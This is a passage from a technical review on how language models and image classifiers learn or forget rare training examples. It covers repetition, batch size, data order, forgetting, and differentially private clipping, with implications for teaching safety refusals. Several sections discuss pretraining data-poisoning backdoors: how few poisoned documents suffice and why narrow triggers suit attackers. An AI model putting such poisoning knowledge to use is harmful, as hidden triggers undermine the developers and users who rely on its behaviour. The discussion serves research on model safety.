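In *Hubble*, by contrast, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that on nearly all tests, a language model trained on more data memorized less from the same number of copies of a text. They built the Hubble models for research on memorization, inserting book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data and repeating each text up to 256 times. They compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts.

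How the two studies measured success may explain part of the difference. Souly and colleagues counted a behavior as learned if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, rose by more than 50 after the cue. With 250 documents it rose by more than 200, so the behavior would still have counted as learned if dilution had moderately weakened it. Wei and colleagues used more sensitive measures, such as the loss on each inserted passage and how accurately the model recalled personal details.

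### Forgetting and limited capacity

Forgetting could also produce both patterns. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had lost its memorization of them by the end. Inserting the texts only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on ordinary data gradually weakened a backdoor.

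A simple calculation shows why forgetting makes share important. Suppose that each rare example adds one unit to what the model has stored, and that half of the stored amount disappears every 10,000 steps. If 100 rare examples arrive at even intervals, the amount stored just after the last one is:

| Length of training (steps) | Steps between rare examples | Amount stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 97 |
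| 10,000 | 100 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2 |

In a short training run, the model forgets almost nothing, so the result depends on the number of rare examples. In a run much longer than the time the model takes to forget an example, old examples hardly count. The result then depends on how closely spaced the recent rare examples are, and thus on their share of the data.

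Larger models seem to forget more slowly. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of simple tasks. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task after each batch, then forgot it as training on common tasks resumed. Wide networks retained more between batches and gradually learned the task.

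Their explanation is that a wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, so the gradients from those tasks weaken and stop overwriting what the network has learned about the rare one. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so their gradients stay strong. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned new tasks that were both infrequent and complex, and gradients from different tasks interfered with each other less in those models. This could help explain why 250 documents were still enough for Souly and colleagues' largest models, which had more capacity as well as more data.

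Limited capacity can prevent a network from learning a rare task however long it trains. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, a network of width N can keep N features, and the average loss is lowest when it keeps those with the highest utility. Utility is the frequency of a task multiplied by the strength of the feature within that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059. A rare task that makes up the other 5% and has one feature of strength 1 has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features minimizes the average loss by using all four for the common task, while a network with room for five also learns the rare one. This limit follows from the average loss, so it would exist without any gradient noise.

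*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can fail to learn facts when their share of the training data falls below a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues mixed short biographies of 320,000 fictional people with ordinary web text and trained a language model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model recalled almost none of the facts. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. Longer training hardly helped, and at a 20% share the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a small model reduces its average loss more by learning general patterns in web text than by storing individual facts. When they randomly discarded some of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more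 often, the model memorized significantly more people.

At the 20% share, each biography made up about 0.00006% of the training data. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study learned a backdoor from a share less than three times as large, 0.00016%. The results probably differed so much because the small model had fewer than 1% as many parameters and had to store 1.6 million facts (five for each person), whereas the backdoor was a single association. More complicated behaviors may need a larger share. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models barely learned a complex behavior when its share of the data was very low, although larger models did better.

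### Storing an example versus learning its rule

A safety example is useful only if the model applies the same rule to requests it has not seen. Most of the evidence above concerns easier tasks, such as recalling a particular text or responding to a particular cue.

Backdoors are a poor model for safety rules because a successful backdoor is narrow. When Souly and colleagues tested their models on phrases that resembled the cue, the models mostly behaved normally. This suits an attacker because it makes the backdoor hard to notice. A safety rule this narrow would fail, because the model would refuse a disguised request for poison but comply if the disguise changed slightly.

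A distinctive cue is also unusually easy to learn. The backdoor documents all contain the same phrase and teach the same response, so their gradients reinforce one another. Ordinary text does not contain the phrase, so it adds little gradient noise to the parameters that respond to it. By the earlier signal-to-noise calculation, a rare group can stand out after about one example if common examples add no noise in the direction it needs, but may require 10,000 if they add a lot. Disguised requests are closer to the second case, because each may use a different disguise and each resembles harmless texts that call for the opposite response. So 250 examples may not be enough to teach a model to recognize disguised requests, even though 250 documents can teach a backdoor.

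The Hubble models offer a more direct test, because some of the inserted texts were questions from standard benchmarks. On three benchmarks, inserting a question and its answer just once raised accuracy on the inserted questions. When Wei and colleagues tested the models on other questions from the same benchmarks, they found small gains on two benchmarks but otherwise no improvement over models trained without any of the questions.

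On WinoGrande, memorization made the models worse. Each question in this benchmark is a sentence with a gap to fill with one of two nouns, and the questions come in pairs where a small change of wording switches the answer. In "The book did not fit in the bag because the ___ was too large", the answer is "book", but it becomes "bag" if "large" is changed to "small". After training on one question of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on questions unrelated to their training data. They also did worse on memorized questions in a new format, such as multiple choice, than on unseen questions in that format. This suggests that the models had linked an answer to the wording without learning why it was correct. A chatbot that memorized a refusal to one dangerous catalogue entry could similarly refuse a harmless entry with nearly the same wording.

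The image experiments gave a more favorable result, since memorizing one image helped with similar images. But the similar images came from the same class, so they needed the same answer. Coupling helps in that case but does harm when a small change in the input reverses the correct answer. Safety examples include both cases, because a model should refuse new versions of a dangerous request but not harmless requests that resemble it.

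Varying the wording of training examples can help a model learn their content as well as their exact wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. When a test gave only the person's name, the larger of these models recalled personal details more accurately than a model trained on many exact copies. But models trained on reworded versions of questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, still failed to answer the original questions.

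Models can learn a general rule from a small part of their data under the right conditions. Gu and colleagues included training examples that showed how to calculate the slope of a line between two points, with new random coordinates each time. The models solved randomly generated problems only when the share of these examples was high enough. There are about 100 million possible pairs of points, so memorizing a modest number of answers would not have been enough. However, every example showed the same calculation clearly, and no similar example contradicted its correct answer.

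Safety examples are usually less clear about which rule they are meant to teach. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a request's intent from its surface wording, and suggests that standard refusals can become tied to words common in harmful requests, which would lead a model to refuse harmless requests containing them. If a small safety dataset always pairs "poison" with a refusal, a model can fit every example perfectly by learning to refuse either requests that contain the word or requests that are dangerous. Only new examples can separate the two rules, such as a dangerous request that avoids the word and a harmless question about poisonous plants.

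## Whether changing batch size or data order changes what is learned

Training with larger batches is the most direct test of whether gradient noise suppresses rare examples, but batch size rarely changes on its own. One step of plain SGD moves the parameters by η/B times the sum of the gradients in the batch, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. Over T steps, a group with share p appears about pBT times. Its total push is therefore ηpT times its gradient, as long as that gradient stays the same. The accumulated noise is typically proportional to η√(T/B). The effect of a tenfold larger batch depends on what else the experimenter keeps fixed:

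| What stays fixed | Total push from the rare group | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and number of steps | unchanged | 3.2 times smaller |
| Learning rate and amount of data | 10 times smaller | 10 times smaller |
| Amount of data, with a learning rate 10 times higher | unchanged | unchanged |

Only the comparison in the first row reduces the noise relative to the rare group's contribution to the gradient. It needs much more compute, because the run with larger batches must process ten times as many examples.

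### Single-pass training and the "golden path"

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Beyond Implicit Bias* for two image classifiers and a language model. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m (an artificially generated version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images), ConvNext-T on ImageNet, and GPT-2 Small on C4 (a collection of web text). For each model, they compared training on fresh data with training repeatedly on a smaller set of 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m, 128,000 images from ImageNet or about 100 million tokens from C4. ImageNet is too small for a single pass, so they approximated one with ten epochs of randomly cropped and flipped images.

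Larger batches had lower test loss than smaller ones throughout training on fresh data, but when data was repeated, their loss was lower only at first and later plateaued at a higher level.

An earlier experiment agrees with the result for repeated data. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps at each batch size, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Test accuracy was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 but 92.5% with batches of 16,384, even though very large batches can reach a lower training loss. So noise can change which solution a network reaches when it sees the same examples many times. Most language-model pretraining is closer to a single pass, where Vyas and colleagues found no such benefit from noise.

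They considered two explanations for why small batches did worse on fresh data. In the first, which they call a "fork in the road", noise sends the network to a different region of parameter space. In the second, the "golden path" hypothesis, SGD follows roughly the same path as full-batch gradient descent, and noise only slows it down and makes it wobble.

To test whether noise sends networks down a different path, researchers changed the batch size partway through training. They trained GPT-2 Small on batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then on batches of 512 at the same learning rate. After the switch, its loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as a model trained with large batches from the start, but some steps behind. When they switched from large to small batches instead, the loss rose immediately and then followed the small-batch curve.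 ResNet-18 behaved similarly. If noise had sent the networks down a different path, changing the batch size should not have brought them back so quickly.

Two models can have the same average loss and still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also compared predictions. For each test input, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' output probabilities, then averaged over the test data. In the image experiment, they switched a ResNet-18 from batches of 32 to batches of 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. Its predictions then differed from those of a large-batch model with the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random starting points differed from each other. The result was the same for GPT-2 Small. Models that kept their small batches differed more from the large-batch models.

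Vyas and colleagues conclude that implicit regularization from noise does not affect what the network computes in single-pass training, although the modified loss described earlier also applies to a single pass. They support the golden path hypothesis with a proof for a quadratic loss, in which noise raises the expected loss but leaves the average position of the parameters unchanged. The proof assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, so it does not cover uneven noise, which could make the parameters drift.

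None of these comparisons measured rare groups separately. If two models disagreed completely about a group that makes up one in a thousand test examples, this would add at most 0.001 to the average difference in their predictions. The smallest GPT-2 batches contained about 131,000 tokens, so the experiments also did not cover very noisy training, where noise should most impair learning from rare groups.

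A rare feature could also remain unlearned after the average loss recovers. In the earlier example of stochastic collapse, 100,000 single-example steps shrank a feature almost to zero. If training then switched to batches of 100 at the same learning rate, the feature would need about 130,000 more steps to reach 0.1, compared with about 23,000 if it had never collapsed. The average loss could return to the golden path almost immediately, while the rare group remained unlearned for most of those 130,000 steps. Measuring the rare group's loss after changing the batch size would test this.

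### Rare groups at different batch sizes

Studies that do report results for separate groups mostly let the number of steps vary with the batch size. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), researchers trained ResNet-18 on seven collections of images of faces, people, skin conditions and birds. They trained for up to 100 epochs and stopped early if results on held-out data stopped improving. The table gives the score for the worst group, which is accuracy or a similar measure in percent:

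| Data set | Batch of 32 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| UTKFace | 92.2 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| FairFace | 66.6 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| Facet | 64.1 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| HAM10000 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| Fitz17k | 89.5 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Waterbirds | 85.8 | 84.2 | 81.4 |

The worst group scored slightly lower with the largest batches than with the smallest on six of the seven data sets. If noise were the main problem, it should have scored higher. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and the largest batches also had only a thirty-second as many steps per epoch, so the networks may have learned less overall. On Fitz17k, for example, the worst group's score fell by 4.0 points and the overall score by 3.7. The researchers judge the effect of batch size on fairness to be minor and inconsistent, and the choice of optimizer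 usually mattered more.

In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) also found that small batches gave better accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the classes were highly imbalanced, even though many of these batches contained no examples from the rare classes. Batch size hardly affected accuracy when all classes were equally common. The researchers suggest that the noise from small batches reduces overfitting to the common classes. However, their batch-size results are for overall test accuracy, which does not show whether the improvement came from the rare classes.

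*Background Splitting* (2020) tested batch size on the task of finding images of rare classes in a collection where most images belonged to none of them. With ordinary fine-tuning, large batches of 512 gave the best overall results. Larger batches made the classifier more precise, meaning that a larger share of the images it assigned to a rare class belonged there, but it also missed more of the images that did. For a chatbot, that would mean fewer false refusals but more missed dangerous requests. Small batches could do slightly better when training ran much longer at a lower learning rate, which suggests that part of the difference came from the training schedule.

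Experiments on language models provide stronger evidence that small batches can make models remember fewer individual facts and passages. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that a partly trained language model, OLMo-7B, forgot facts faster when its training continued with a smaller batch size than when it continued with the usual one, so a fact would have to appear more often for the model to retain it. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with 1 billion parameters reproduced training passages word for word more often when they trained with larger batches. The effect was strongest for passages that appeared more than 32 times. The models trained with smaller batches took more steps for the same amount of computation, so a shortage of steps cannot explain why they memorized less.

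Forgetting is a better explanation. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) retrained smaller versions of its language model, which finds web pages by generating their addresses, with different batch sizes. It found that forgetting depended on the learning rate summed over all steps, regardless of batch size. At a fixed learning rate, small batches therefore cause more forgetting between two appearances of the same fact, because more steps separate them.

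With Adam, gradient noise may also reduce what the model learns from each appearance by enlarging the denominator of the update, as in the earlier estimate. If noise accounts for most of the denominator, one appearance's contribution to the update is proportional to η/√B. Doubling the batch at the same learning rate makes this contribution 29% smaller but halves the number of steps before the fact appears again. Doubling the learning rate as well makes the contribution 41% larger than it was originally, with about the same amount of forgetting.

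*Octen-WebGR* reports results that fit this estimate. When the researchers doubled the batch size for a model with 4 billion parameters and raised the learning rate in proportion, the share of test queries it answered correctly on its first answer rose from 37.9% to 43.5%. Noise may therefore hinder learning from rare examples under Adam by shrinking the useful part of each step, even if it does not push the network toward regions where examples agree.

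### Data order and group fairness

Changing the order of the data changes the noise in individual steps without changing the examples, the batch size or the learning rate. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, used this to study why a network's treatment of men and women can differ from one training run to the next. For their main task, they trained a small network for 300 epochs, with batches of 128, to predict from census data whether a person had a high income. They measured the average difference between men and women in how often the network correctly predicted a high income and how often it wrongly predicted one.

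The researchers ran the training 50 times with the same data order but different initial parameters, and another 50 times with the same initial parameters but different data orders. For each pair of runs, they compared how the gap between men and women changed from epoch to epoch. With the same data order, the average correlation was 0.94, so the gap rose and fell at almost the same times in both runs. With different orders, it was 0.04. Two other tasks gave similar results, as did training with batches of 16. Data order therefore caused nearly all the variation in fairness, while overall performance stayed fairly stable.

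The variation came mainly from women with high incomes, the smallest group in the data. A small group's accuracy would fluctuate more even if every individual prediction were equally stable, because the changes average out less. But Ganesh and colleagues show that the individual predictions for these women were also less stable. The share of them whose predicted income category changed at least once between epochs was almost twice that of any other group.

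The most recent batches affected fairness most. Ganesh and colleagues collected 1,000 saved networks from different runs and epochs, then trained them all on the same sequence of batches. Within one epoch of 1,070 batches, the networks' fairness scores became very similar, whatever their earlier training. All the networks moved toward a small gap between men and women if the batches came from the end of an epoch that had produced a small gap, and toward a large gap if that epoch had produced a large one.

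This allowed them to steer group accuracy. They rearranged one epoch of data so that the final batches contained a chosen ratio of high-income to low-income women, and moved the leftover examples to the beginning. The network was still trained on every example once, but its accuracy on each group of women changed substantially. Overall accuracy changed little unless the ratio was extreme. Equal numbers of high-income and low-income women at the end reduced the gap between men and women about as well as established fairness methods, while a ratio of one to three increased it.

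*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports a more stable result for language models. The researchers inserted a special batch once during training and tracked how much of it the model remembered. The model's memory of the batch declined toward a baseline that barely depended on data order. But this was an average over the whole batch, and the networks of Ganesh and colleagues were also much more stable on average than on their smallest group.

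### Worse on average or only less predictable

Ganesh and colleagues show that noise makes predictions for a minority less reliable, which is different from making them worse on average. They report no lower-noise setting for comparison because networks trained with larger batches or lower learning rates had trouble converging even after 300 epochs. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether the minority would have done better with less noise.

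Common fairness measures can also make random variation look like a systematic disadvantage. Suppose two groups are equally accurate on average, but the difference between them varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average size of the gap is then about 2.4 points. Worst-group accuracy has the same problem. If each group's accuracy averages 80% and varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lower accuracy in each run is about 78.3% on average. To detect a real disadvantage, researchers need to average each group's accuracy separately over many runs at each noise level.

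Random movement of the parameters can raise the average loss even when their average is correct. Near a minimum with curvature a, fluctuations with variance v add av/2 to the expected loss. Noise from common examples can therefore raise the loss on a rare group whose loss is steep, even if the parameters don't drift away from the group's solution. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces these fluctuations. They are a milder problem than a network never learning the group, but they still matter for safety. If a chatbot's refusals of disguised poison requests fluctuated as much as the predictions for high-income women, a test of one saved version would be poor evidence about the next.

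### Larger steps from single examples

Small batches also give each example more influence over the step that contains it. In plain SGD, this influence is η/B per example, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Smith, Elsen and De use the same ratio to measure how strongly noise affects training, so changing either the learning rate or the batch size changes both the noise and each example's influence. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the larger step per example can matter a great deal when a network memorizes individual examples.

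Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied how language models memorize private information during fine-tuning. In one experiment, the task in most of the 2,000 training examples was to copy contact details from a messy file about a job applicant. In a small share, the task was instead to give the applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that did not appear in the file. The model could learn these answers only by memorizing them. To measure memorization, they compared the probability the model assigned to the correct number with the probability assigned to it by a model trained on different applicants.

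The models memorized the secrets more strongly when the secrets made up 1% of the data than when they were more common, even though only about 15% of the batches of 16 would have contained one. The models also memorized these 20 examples far better in the mixture than when trained on them alone. By the probability comparison, memorization in the mixture was about 66 times as strong for a model with 70 million parameters and 15 times as strong for one with 160 million, though the results varied widely between runs.

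The main reason was longer training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out examples. A model trained only on random numbers reached that point after one epoch, because the numbers contained no general pattern to learn. In the mixture, the common examples kept improving the held-out loss for about ten epochs, and each epoch trained the model on the secrets again, giving it more opportunity to memorize them. The experiment shows that a model can strongly memorize rare examples among noisy common ones, but it does not measure how much stronger the memorization would have been with less noise.

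However, more passes do not always lead to more memorization. In a similar mixture with rare medical cases, a model trained at a low learning rate showed almost no memorization after 129 epochs, while one trained at the usual rate had memorized the cases strongly after 24. Memorization also rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 sets of experiments on other data. For medical cases, it rose even when the models were compared at the same training loss. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suspect that a larger step stores more of an example's details before later updates overwrite them, but they have not tested this explanation. Higher learning rates also increase gradient noise, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise generally stops networks from fitting individual examples.

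In their most direct test, they trained the model on one example at a time. On the medical cases, a single pass with one step per example produced as much memorization as 70 epochs with batches of 16 at the same learning rate, although the loss on held-out cases was worse. With plain SGD, each example would have 16 times as much influence on its own step as it would in a batch of 16. With Adam, it would have closer to four times as much if gradient noise accounted for most of the denominator. On student essays, where the private details were a few words in a long text, single-example steps produced little memorization, and several epochs of ordinary batches produced more.

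This test increased both the noise and the influence of each example, so it cannot separate their effects. The results suggest that the benefit of greater influence outweighed any harm from the extra noise, at least for memorizing short facts. Performance on new cases got worse, so the test gives no reason to expect single-example training to teach a safety rule well.

A cleaner experiment would keep the size and timing of the steps from rare examples fixed, and reduce the noise from common examples by averaging their gradients over a much larger batch. If the network then learned more from the rare examples, the noise had probably been suppressing that learning.

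## What gradient clipping and added noise do to atypical data

Some training methods deliberately suppress unusual gradients. The best-studied is differentially private training, which aims to stop anyone from working out what a network learned from a single example, such as one patient's record. It limits each example's influence and then adds random noise, so it shows how strong suppression affects atypical data.

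### How differentially private training works

Take two data sets that differ by one example. Let P₁ be the probability that training on the first produces a network with some chosen property, and P₂ the same probability for the second. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of data sets and every property,

P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Many experiments use ε = 8, which lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of almost 3,000. The guarantee covers the worst case, so it is stronger than this factor suggests. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that an attacker who has narrowed a person's identity to 18 equally likely candidates still cannot expect to pick the right one more than half the time.

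The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary SGD in two ways. It first applies per-example clipping, which multiplies each gradient g by min(1, C/|g|) so that none is longer than C. It then adds noise to the sum:

new ω = old ω − (η/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + σCz]

Here z contains an independent, normally distributed random number for each parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise.

Per-example clipping shrinks the longest gradients the most. Suppose a batch contains 99 gradients of length 1 in the same direction and one gradient of length 10 at a right angle to them. The average gradient then has a common component of 0.99 and a rare component of 0.1. Clipping each gradient at length 1 leaves the common component at 0.99 but cuts the rare one to 0.01.

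Global-norm clipping, which is more common in language model training, shrinks the averaged batch gradient instead. In this example the average has a norm of 0.995, so a limit of 1 has no effect, and a limit of 0.5 roughly halves both components and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Across batches, however, global-norm clipping can also reduce the weight of rare examples. Suppose the rare gradient has length 1,000 and appears in one batch in ten. The other nine batches have an average gradient of length 1, so a clipping limit of 1 doesn't change them. The batch with the rare example has an average gradient about 10 long, so clipping shrinks both its rare and common components tenfold. Over many batches, the mean rare component falls from 1 to 0.1, while the mean common component falls only from 1 to 0.91.

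### The first evidence of unequal effects

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD costs rare groups more accuracy than common ones. In their most detailed experiment, they reduced the number of 8s in the MNIST handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500 and trained a small network with and without each of the two steps:

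| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no added noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Added noise only | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

With both clipping and noise, accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its examples, fell only from 99% to 98%. On the digit 8, the rare class, either step alone lowered accuracy by four points, but the two together lowered it by 20. The 8s could produce gradients large enough to stand out from the noise if they were not clipped, and if there was no noise, their clipped gradients could still slowly change parameters that other classes did not need. With both steps, the average gradient of the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 epochs, of which clipping removed more than 99%, and further training did not close the accuracy gap.

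Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare kinds of plants and animals. But the private network still classified reptiles well, even though they were fairly rare in the nature photographs.

Later work suggests that gradient length matters more than group size. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) found unequal losses between men and women in two census data sets that were balanced by sex. They also cite cases in which the larger group lost more because its gradients were longer. DP-SGD therefore suppresses atypical examples more directly than rare ones, though examples are often both, because a network that has seen few examples of a group tends to make large errors on it.

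### Direction, length and noise

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of a batch gradient. In the example with 100 gradients, the length barely changes, from 0.995 to 0.990, but the gradient turns by about five degrees toward the common examples. A higher learning rate can make up for a shorter gradient but cannot correct its direction, and the error accumulates if clipping turns most batch gradients the same way.

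Esipova and colleagues compared how clipping affects accuracy through the length and the direction of each batch gradient by training two networks without added noise. One used the original direction with the clipped length, and the other used the clipped direction with the original length. On a version of MNIST with few 8s, the first network classified 93.5% of 8s correctly and the second 84.1%. For the digit 2, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%. Accuracy was lower when clipping changed the direction than when it changed the length, especially for the rare class.

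Esipova and colleagues regard added noise as less serious than clipping because it is zero on average and its errors tend to cancel. Like ordinary gradient noise, it can still raise the loss on groups whose losses are steep. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results suggest that noise matters a great deal once clipping has weakened the rare gradients, since the rare class lost another 16 points when they added noise to clipped gradients.

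As a remedy, Esipova and colleagues propose shrinking all gradients in a batch by the same factor. Their method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, uses a length Z that should exceed the length of nearly every gradient, and multiplies each gradient by C/Z. It clips the few gradients longer than Z and adjusts Z during training. The table gives its accuracy on two data sets. In CelebA, the task was to tell men from women, and photographs of people wearing glasses were the rarer, harder group.

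| Group | Not private | DP-SGD | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, digit 8 (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| CelebA, no glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, glasses (rarer) | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

The method recovers much of the lost accuracy, which supports the claim that gradient direction matters. But private training still lowers accuracy on the 8s by 19 points, compared with six for the 2s. Uniform shrinking preserves the direction of most batches, so a change of direction probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. Shrinking also makes the gradients smaller while the added noise stays the same size, so the noise probably accounts for part of the gap.

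### Long-tailed data

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) connects these results to Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare kinds of example requires memorization. It analyzes a two-layer network in which each input combines a feature u, shared by every member of a class, with a random pattern that varies between examples but has a different structure in each class. The network can recognize a class by learning the shared feature or by memorizing the patterns. In this model, atypical examples are those whose patterns are an unusually close match for what a non-private network has memorized.

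Their theorem bounds the test error for each route. Added noise weakens the shared-feature route by an amount proportional to

|u| × √(2 log(2/q))

and the memorization route by an amount proportional to

a × √(d + L²)

where q is the chance that the bound fails, a is the largest factor by which the class structure stretches the random pattern, d is the number of input dimensions and L measures how atypical the examples are. The important difference is d. In one of their simulations, d was 1,000, |u| was 0.5 and a was at least 0.5. If q is 0.05, the second amount is more than 11 times the first.

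In that simulation, the model learned the shared feature and the patterns to a similar degree under ordinary training, but learned the feature far better than the patterns under private training. Zhang and colleagues then trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with ε = 8, a clipping limit of 1 and batches of 256. They ranked test images by how much each contributed to the variation within its class. Networks trained without privacy had nearly the same accuracy on the most and least atypical images, while those trained with privacy were significantly less accurate on the most atypical ones.

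The theorem compares upper limits on error, so it does not strictly prove that atypical examples do worse. In the experiments, private networks are less accurate overall, and any weak network may do worst on unusual images. A comparison with a non-private network of the same overall accuracy would help test this explanation. The theory does separate privacy noise from ordinary gradient noise, because it assumes that each batch contains a fixed share of the training set, which makes the ordinary noise very small when the training set is large.

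### Adaptive clipping

A low clipping limit C distorts the average gradient, while a high one requires more noise, since the noise is proportional to C. Adaptive methods adjust the limit during training so that a target share of gradients exceeds it.

Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, show how adaptive clipping can go wrong. They use gradient descent on the squared error to estimate the mean of a data set in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1, so the correct answer is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, the gradients from the 0s shrink and the method lowers the clipping threshold C to match. Eventually nearly every gradient has the same tiny length after clipping, and the estimate goes to 0 because there are more 0s than 1s.

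A fixed limit causes a milder version of the same failure. In this problem, full-batch gradient descent with a limit C below 0.6 settles at 2C/3, where the clipped gradients sum to zero. With C = 0.1, the estimate is 0.067 instead of 0.4. More generally, if a share p of the values are 1 and the rest are 0, the estimate settles at pC/(1 − p) for any C below 1 − p. For p = 0.001 and C = 0.1, the estimate is a tenth of the correct answer.

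Zhao and colleagues fix the adaptive method by setting a minimum for C. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a version of MNIST with few 8s, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over unrestricted adaptive clipping and by five over a fixed limit. Fashion-MNIST has equal numbers of images in every class, and accuracy is lowest on classes that look alike, such as shirts and coats. The benefit therefore extends to examples that are easy to confuse, even if they are common.

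*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) combines adaptive clipping with a gradual limit, multiplying each gradient by tanh(C/|g|) so that its length approaches C smoothly. On hospital and income data, this reduced differences in loss between demographic groups by up to 87% compared with DP-SGD and up to 48% compared with ordinary adaptive clipping. Gradual clipping with a fixed limit did not reliably help. This may be because it restores little of the rare component. In the example with 100 gradients, at C = 1, it raises the ratio of the rare component to the common one from 0.010 to 0.013, whereas the ratio without clipping is 0.10.

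A smaller gap between groups can also be misleading, because both groups may have higher loss. Soleymani and colleagues compare their results on income data with those of Esipova and colleagues and report a smaller difference in loss between men and women, 0.168 instead of 0.21. But the loss was higher for both groups, at 0.364 instead of 0.18 for women and 0.532 instead of 0.39 for men. The experiments used different training setups, so they do not show which method is better.

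### Pretraining and tuning

Private training does not always widen gaps between groups. Berrada and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on 14 million public photographs, then fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. They measured the chance that the classifier would rank a patient with a condition above one without it (the AUC). On one set of 224,000 X-rays, the AUC was 89.24% with ε = 8 and 89.97% without privacy. On a second set, the private classifier did not have systematically larger gaps between age, sex and race groups than the non-private one, although results for small groups varied more.

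Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from a pretrained network in their experiment with faces and still found a gap. Berrada and colleagues used much larger batches than usual, which dilute the added noise, and carefully tuned the amount of noise. Their groups may also have been less atypical in what the model had to learn. If a disease looks similar in men and women, learning to recognize it in one group helps with the other. Learning from other examples helps less with disguised dangerous requests, which resemble harmless texts.

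Tuning alone is less reliable. An earlier study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that unequal effects arise mainly when researchers reuse settings chosen for non-private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six data sets, trying up to 384 combinations of settings on each. Before tuning, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of them. Tuning for overall performance removed the extra gap on one of the four, reduced it on another and did not significantly improve it on CelebA or MNIST. DPSGD-Global-Adapt was not dependable either, since after tuning it improved the accuracy gap on only two of the six data sets.

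Whether the gap widens also depends on the measure used. Demelius and colleagues found that DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC on one census data set, and found the reverse on another. The X-ray result uses AUC, so it does not rule out a gap in accuracy.

### Why ordinary gradient noise is different

Clipping changes the average step, which ordinary batch noise leaves unchanged. In the mean-estimation example, clipping gives the wrong answer even when every step uses all the data, so a larger batch would not correct the error.

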